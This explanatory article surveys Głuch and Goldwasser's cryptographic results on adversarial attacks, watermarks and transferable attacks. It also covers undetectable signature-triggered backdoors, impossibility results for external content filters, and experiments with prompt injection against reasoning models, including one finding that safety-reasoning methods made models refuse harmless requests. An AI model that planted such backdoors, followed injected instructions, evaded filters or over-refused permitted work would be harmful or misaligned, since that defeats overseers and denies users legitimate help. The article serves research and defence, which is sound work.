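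Suppose Bob errs on only 0.4 percent of all points, when 2 percent is allowed. If his errors all lie in a strip along the line, and the strip contains 2 percent of the points, he is wrong on a fifth of the strip. Half of Alice's batch comes from there, so he gets 10 percent of the batch wrong, which is well above the 4 percent needed for a transferable attack but below the 14 percent that a defense may tolerate. Głuch and colleagues treat such an attack as ruling out a defense, which doesn't quite follow from these numbers. On the same estimate, halving Bob's budget would double his errors on the batch to 20 percent, more than a defense may tolerate.

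The attack needs both kinds of input. Alice uses ordinary points to learn the line, because with encrypted points alone she would learn it only in encrypted form and wouldn't know which points to choose. She then encrypts the points she chooses so that Bob can't see that they cluster around the line.

Alice can even have less computing power than Bob, because as ε shrinks, the budget she needs grows as 1/ε^1.3, while the budget she can withstand from Bob grows as 1/ε². With the constants in the proof, though, her budget is smaller than his only when ε is below about one in fourteen million.

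Głuch and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any transferable attack on a learnable task yields two sources of data that are easy to sample and really different, but no program within Bob's budget can tell them apart. One source produces natural batches and the other produces Alice's, and they must differ because a trained model makes few errors on the first and many on the second. Oded Goldreich showed in 1990 that such pairs are equivalent to pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random. Cryptographers can build encryption from these generators. Głuch and his colleagues call transferable attacks and cryptography "equivalent", in quotation marks. The two directions don't match exactly, since the construction starts from fully homomorphic encryption and the converse yields something weaker that is secure only against a fixed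 budget.

The three-way theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but the encrypted example does. Its encryption is secure if it is hard to estimate the length of the shortest step from one point to another in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The Learning With Errors problem connects the encryption's security to this lattice problem.

Because of the link with cryptography, Głuch and colleagues conjecture that defenses will eventually exist for the classification tasks that matter for safety, despite years of failed attempts. Transferable attacks require cryptography, and they think the same is probably true of watermarks that withstand a well-equipped thief. They suspect that cryptography is rare in practical tasks. But a task can involve cryptography unintentionally, if no efficient test can tell its hard cases from its easy ones. In an appendix, they also suggest,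 less optimistically, that attacks may transfer more readily as models take on harder tasks.

### Backdoors and the limits of the theorem

Two other groups had used cryptography to study backdoors. In 2022 Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that its users can't detect. In one of their constructions, the classifier changes its answer when an input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the signing key can produce such inputs, and nobody else with limited computing power can find one by querying the model. The backdoor in a second construction stays hidden even from someone who sees the model's weights and training data. But an undetectable backdoor may still be easy to remove. Randomized smoothing, the method Głuch had studied in 2019, destroys some undetectable backdoors. Głuch and colleagues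 require a watermark to survive every removal method that the thief has the resources to carry out.

Paul Christiano and colleagues independently studied a different game at about the same time, in 2024. An attacker alters a model so that it misbehaves on one secret trigger, and a defender who sees the model and an input must decide whether the input is the trigger. They proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed exactly when the class of models has bounded VC dimension. This resembles Głuch's result, but in Christiano's game the attacker also chooses the distribution of inputs, which Głuch and colleagues keep fixed. The main theorem of Głuch's group also covers every learnable classification task, while Christiano's group proved results for particular classes. Christiano and colleagues also used cryptography to show that defenders with limited computing power can't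 catch some backdoors.

The three-way theorem doesn't extend to language models as it stands. Bob's defense compares two sets of answers, which works when every input has one right answer. Two good summaries of the same article may share hardly a sentence, so a difference between them doesn't indicate an error. The encrypted task also allows many right answers, because many different strings encrypt the same answer. It therefore lies outside the theorem and doesn't establish that a classification task can have a transferable attack. Głuch's first paper with Goldwasser studied how producing a good answer and recognising one can differ in difficulty when many answers are right.

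## What has he found with Shafi Goldwasser, and what does he conclude about AI safety?

A defender who suspects an input can reject it or work harder on the answer. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) asked whether working harder can succeed where rejecting inputs provably fails. They found that it can't when every input has one right answer, but sometimes can when many answers are right, as in writing.

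### Detection and mitigation

A defense by detection is essentially the adversarial defense of the three-way theorem: Bob shows Alice his model f, and then only decides whether to flag the batch x that she sends. In a defense by mitigation, he may also draw fresh examples and compute new answers y. The two differ in what they guarantee about Alice's batch, with high probability:

- detection: err(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, or Bob flags the batch;
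- mitigation: err(x, y) ≤ ε, or Bob flags the batch.

Detection therefore has to flag every batch on which the published model does badly, while mitigation can leave such a batch unflagged if the new answers are good.

For classification, anyone who has one of these defenses can build the other. To turn a detector into a mitigator, Bob returns f's own answers along with the flag. To do the reverse, he compares the mitigator's answers with f's and flags the batch if they differ too much, as in the proof of the three-way theorem. Florian Tramèr had proved a similar result for small perturbations, but his conversion needed far too much computation to run. This one needs hardly more time or data than the original defense.

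The comparison fails for generation, where good answers can differ, and Bob would flag almost everything.

### A task that defeats every detector

To rule out a smarter detector, Głuch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial task in which every input has a level. An input of level k carries a short proof that whoever made it holds k different digital signatures. New signatures come only from training examples, and the proofs don't reveal the signatures behind them. A valid answer is another such proof, of level k + √k or higher, so an input of level 100 needs an answer of at least level 110.

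Nearly all natural inputs are easy. Half have level 1, a quarter have level 2, and only about one in a million is above level 20. A model can therefore be very accurate and still fail at high levels. Alice finds such a level by giving the model an easy input and then feeding each answer back as the next input. If the model was trained on 10,000 examples, she passes its limit after roughly 200 rounds, ignoring constants. More training doesn't help Bob, because a stronger model also gives Alice harder inputs.

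Bob would notice an input of level 10,000 if he could read the level, so Alice hides the level with fully homomorphic encryption, as in the earlier transferable attack. Half of all natural inputs in this task are also encrypted, so hers doesn't stand out. Bob might still have trained a model that does better on encrypted inputs than on plain ones, so Głuch and Goldwasser used a special form of the encryption that lets Alice check whether the model fails on the encrypted version too.

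No detector can stop this attack, even if it draws far more examples than Bob used in training and Alice draws only a few. Mitigation can stop it with about √K fresh examples, where K is the number used in training. In the example, a few hundred more signatures let Bob answer the hardest input that Alice can get from his model. She can't go beyond what the improved model can answer because he never shows it to her.

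Bob could also collect the extra examples during training and keep them secret. Głuch and Goldwasser acknowledge this, though they think it more realistic to count the examples as part of answering. The proof therefore depends on Bob keeping something secret from Alice, and shows little about the value of computing after her input arrives.

### Does every attack transfer?

The same paper raised the conjecture that any task with an adversarial attack also has a transferable one. Attacks often transfer in practice, and Głuch and Goldwasser knew of no task proven to allow only attacks that don't transfer. If the conjecture were true, every task would have either a defense or an attack that works against everyone with similar resources. Such attacks might work against people too, since researchers have made images that fool people who see them only briefly.

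Their artificial task refutes one version of the conjecture. The attack on it beats every model trained on K examples but doesn't carry over to models trained on about √K more examples. This doesn't refute a more natural version of the conjecture, because the attack still works on other models with the same amount of training.

In 2026 they revised the paper with Anastasiia Struss and made this question its title: *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* For classification, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss proved that the answer is essentially yes. Their two-way theorem has a quadratic gap between the budgets. For a budget of T operations, and ignoring smaller factors, at least one of these exists:

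- a defense that uses about T² operations and withstands every attacker with T;
- a transferable attack that uses about T² operations and fools every defender with T.

So if attackers with a million operations can break every defense that uses a trillion, a single attacker with about a trillion can fool all defenders with a million at once. The three-way theorem also allowed for a watermark. Its transferable attacks had to beat defenders with at least as much computing power as the attacker, whereas here the attacker may have more than the defenders.

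The revision also improves the probabilities, which were the weak point of the three-way theorem. For attacks that transfer equally well, the limit on how well a defender can tell the attack from natural inputs falls from 0.58 to 0.02, which leaves defenders almost no room to recognise it. The revision also replaces fully homomorphic encryption with ordinary public-key encryption as the assumption behind its example of a transferable attack. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret key can read it. Cryptographers have had such schemes since the 1970s, and their security is a weaker assumption than that of fully homomorphic encryption.

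The two-way theorem fails for generative tasks. To show this, Głuch and colleagues replaced the signatures in the 2025 task with steps of a long computation that nobody can speed up much, even with many computers in parallel. An input contains the state of the computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer gives a state at least √ℓ steps later. As before, Alice uses the model's answers to find a level at which the model fails, then hides that level with encryption.

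Bob can respond with an **active adversarial defense**, which does more computation after seeing the input. He doesn't have to restart the long computation, because he can continue from the state in Alice's input. If she sends a state from step 1,000,000, he needs only about a thousand more steps. He can also do this under encryption, and he needs no secret from training. This removes the objection to the 2025 example, because the defense works from the attacker's own input.

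The task has no ordinary adversarial defense, because a detector can't find the hard inputs. It has no transferable attack either, because even a fairly small defender can do the extra steps. In classification, by contrast, Bob can turn any active defense into an ordinary one of about the same total size, again by checking whether the active defense's answers match the published model's.

### Extra computation in experiments

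Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the question practical, because a developer can give them more computation for each answer without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects attacks on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite a planted message meant to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up facts on a web page that contained hostile instructions. In many of the tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although the researchers had not trained it against these attacks.

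In some cases, however, a little more computation initially helped the attacker, perhaps because the model needed it to follow the planted instruction. Extra reasoning also gave less protection against requests for harmful information. Attackers could often word these requests so that they did not clearly violate the rules, and even human judges disagreed about some of the answers.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied how models decide whether to refuse such requests, and their results are less encouraging. For open models from four families, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning. The classifier's predictions of whether the model would eventually refuse were about 90 percent accurate, averaged over refusals and compliant answers. The decision rarely changed after the first fifth of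 the reasoning, even when the model seemed to be weighing both sides. Existing methods for making models reason about safety mostly made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Zaremba and colleagues, whose clearest gains came on tasks with an unambiguous rule. A model may use extra steps to check an answer against such a rule, yet decide almost at once whether to refuse. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attack resembles its training data. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), longer reasoning made open models more robust while it stayed hidden, but less robust when attackers could see or target the intermediate steps. Secrecy also matters in Głuch and Goldwasser's 2025 example, where mitigation works because Alice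 never sees the stronger model.

These experiments can test a defense only against known attacks, and a defense that survives those may fail against a new one. The existence proof shows that the active defense on the artificial task holds against every attacker within the budget, if the cryptographic assumptions are true. It also shows that better detectors could not have done the same job. The proof does not settle the empirical questions of whether real requests to a language model resemble the artificial task and whether a model's reasoning does the same kind of work as Bob's extra steps.

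### Proving where something was

Głuch and Goldwasser have also worked together on quantum cryptography. Girish, Głuch and colleagues (2026), in *Private Proofs of When and Where*, showed how someone could prove a statement about their past location without revealing anything else about it. They suggest using this to enforce export controls on AI chips. An owner could prove that a chip was running inside a US data center without disclosing which one.

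Verifiers normally check a location by timing the replies to signals they send from different points. A lone cheater elsewhere can't answer all of them in time, but if the signals are ordinary, non-quantum ones, a group of cheaters posted around the place can always fake the replies. Quantum signals make this harder. In one scheme, one verifier sends a quantum particle and a random string, and another sends a second random string from the opposite side. The right way to measure the particle depends on both strings, which first meet at the claimed place. Cheaters can't copy the particle while they wait for the missing string. They could still succeed with enough shared entanglement, so the security proofs assume a limit on how much they have.

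To add privacy, Girish and colleagues have the person first commit to an encryption key, so they can't choose a more convenient one later. The verifiers then send challenges covering every place and time where the person might be. The person sends encrypted replies timed to fit all of these places and times, though most of the replies are dummies. Afterwards, the person can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that their hidden location lay within a certain region.

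The privacy guarantee covers verifiers who try to learn more from the replies, but it assumes that they follow the protocol. For export controls, an inspector would still need a way to tie the answers to a particular chip, because the protocol shows only that something in the region answered the challenges.

### Content filters

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball et al., 2026) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, external filters alone cannot make some language models safe. Głuch and Goldwasser wrote the paper with Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, and it appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

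It has attracted more public attention than his other work. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is stronger than the theorem, which establishes that such models exist. Nobody can therefore promise a filter that works for every model. A filter might still work for a particular model, and the theorem does not settle whether one does for any product on sale. Głuch told the magazine that the group had started from the question "Can we align [language models] externally without understanding how they work inside?" He said the answer was a resounding no, which is right if the method has to work for all models. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) present the result as the centre of a class in a spring course.

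The preprint had a more philosophical title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). In it, Głuch and his coauthors argued that a safe system may need its judgment built into the same model as its intelligence. They contrasted this with a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to build intelligent AI without agency, meaning it doesn't pursue its own goals. They wrote that agency is indispensable in some situations. The abstract of the final version drops the claim about intelligence and judgment.

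### His conclusions about AI safety

Głuch drew practical conclusions from his work in a talk to the ML and cryptography reading group at MIT on 14 October 2025. He argued from the filter result that auditors need access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He presented the result on mitigation as a rule of thumb for allocating computation at answer time when safety is the goal. The theorem suggests using some of it to produce better answers, since on some tasks no amount of detection is enough. He also said the three-way theorem offers an explanation of why attacks often transfer between language models. The explanation is still incomplete, because the three-way theorem covers classification and the later two-way theorem fails for some generative tasks.

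Goldwasser uses much the same framing. On 21 October, the day Głuch spoke at New York University, she gave an online talk for MIT called "What Cryptography Can Tell Us about AI". According to the abstract in *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025), she planned, if time allowed, to discuss how cryptographic assumptions can describe the limits and possibilities of AI safety.

On 30 October, Głuch spoke in London at an invitation-only conference held by the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, described the event as a way to bring more experts in complexity theory and other fields into safety research, including people new to it. Głuch's website lists his talk as "Reasoning Provably Improves Safety for Generation". The proof supports this claim for specially constructed tasks, where "reasoning" means continuing a computation or drawing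 on fresh data.

Ball and colleagues recommend giving a government auditing body access to the internals of language models, including their weights. Their theorem gives a reason not to rely on outside testing alone, but it doesn't show that auditors with the weights would find every problem, and Goldwasser's work on backdoors suggests they might not. A week after Głuch's talk, Neekon Vafa of MIT told the same reading group about backdoors that nobody can detect even with all of a model's weights.

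Ball and colleagues also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, and call this essential "as we approach AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This goes well beyond the theorem about filters, which compares a filter's computing power with that of the model it protects. A company could have large filters and a small total safety budget, or the reverse.

Głuch does not appear to have published a forecast of when AGI will arrive or an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.
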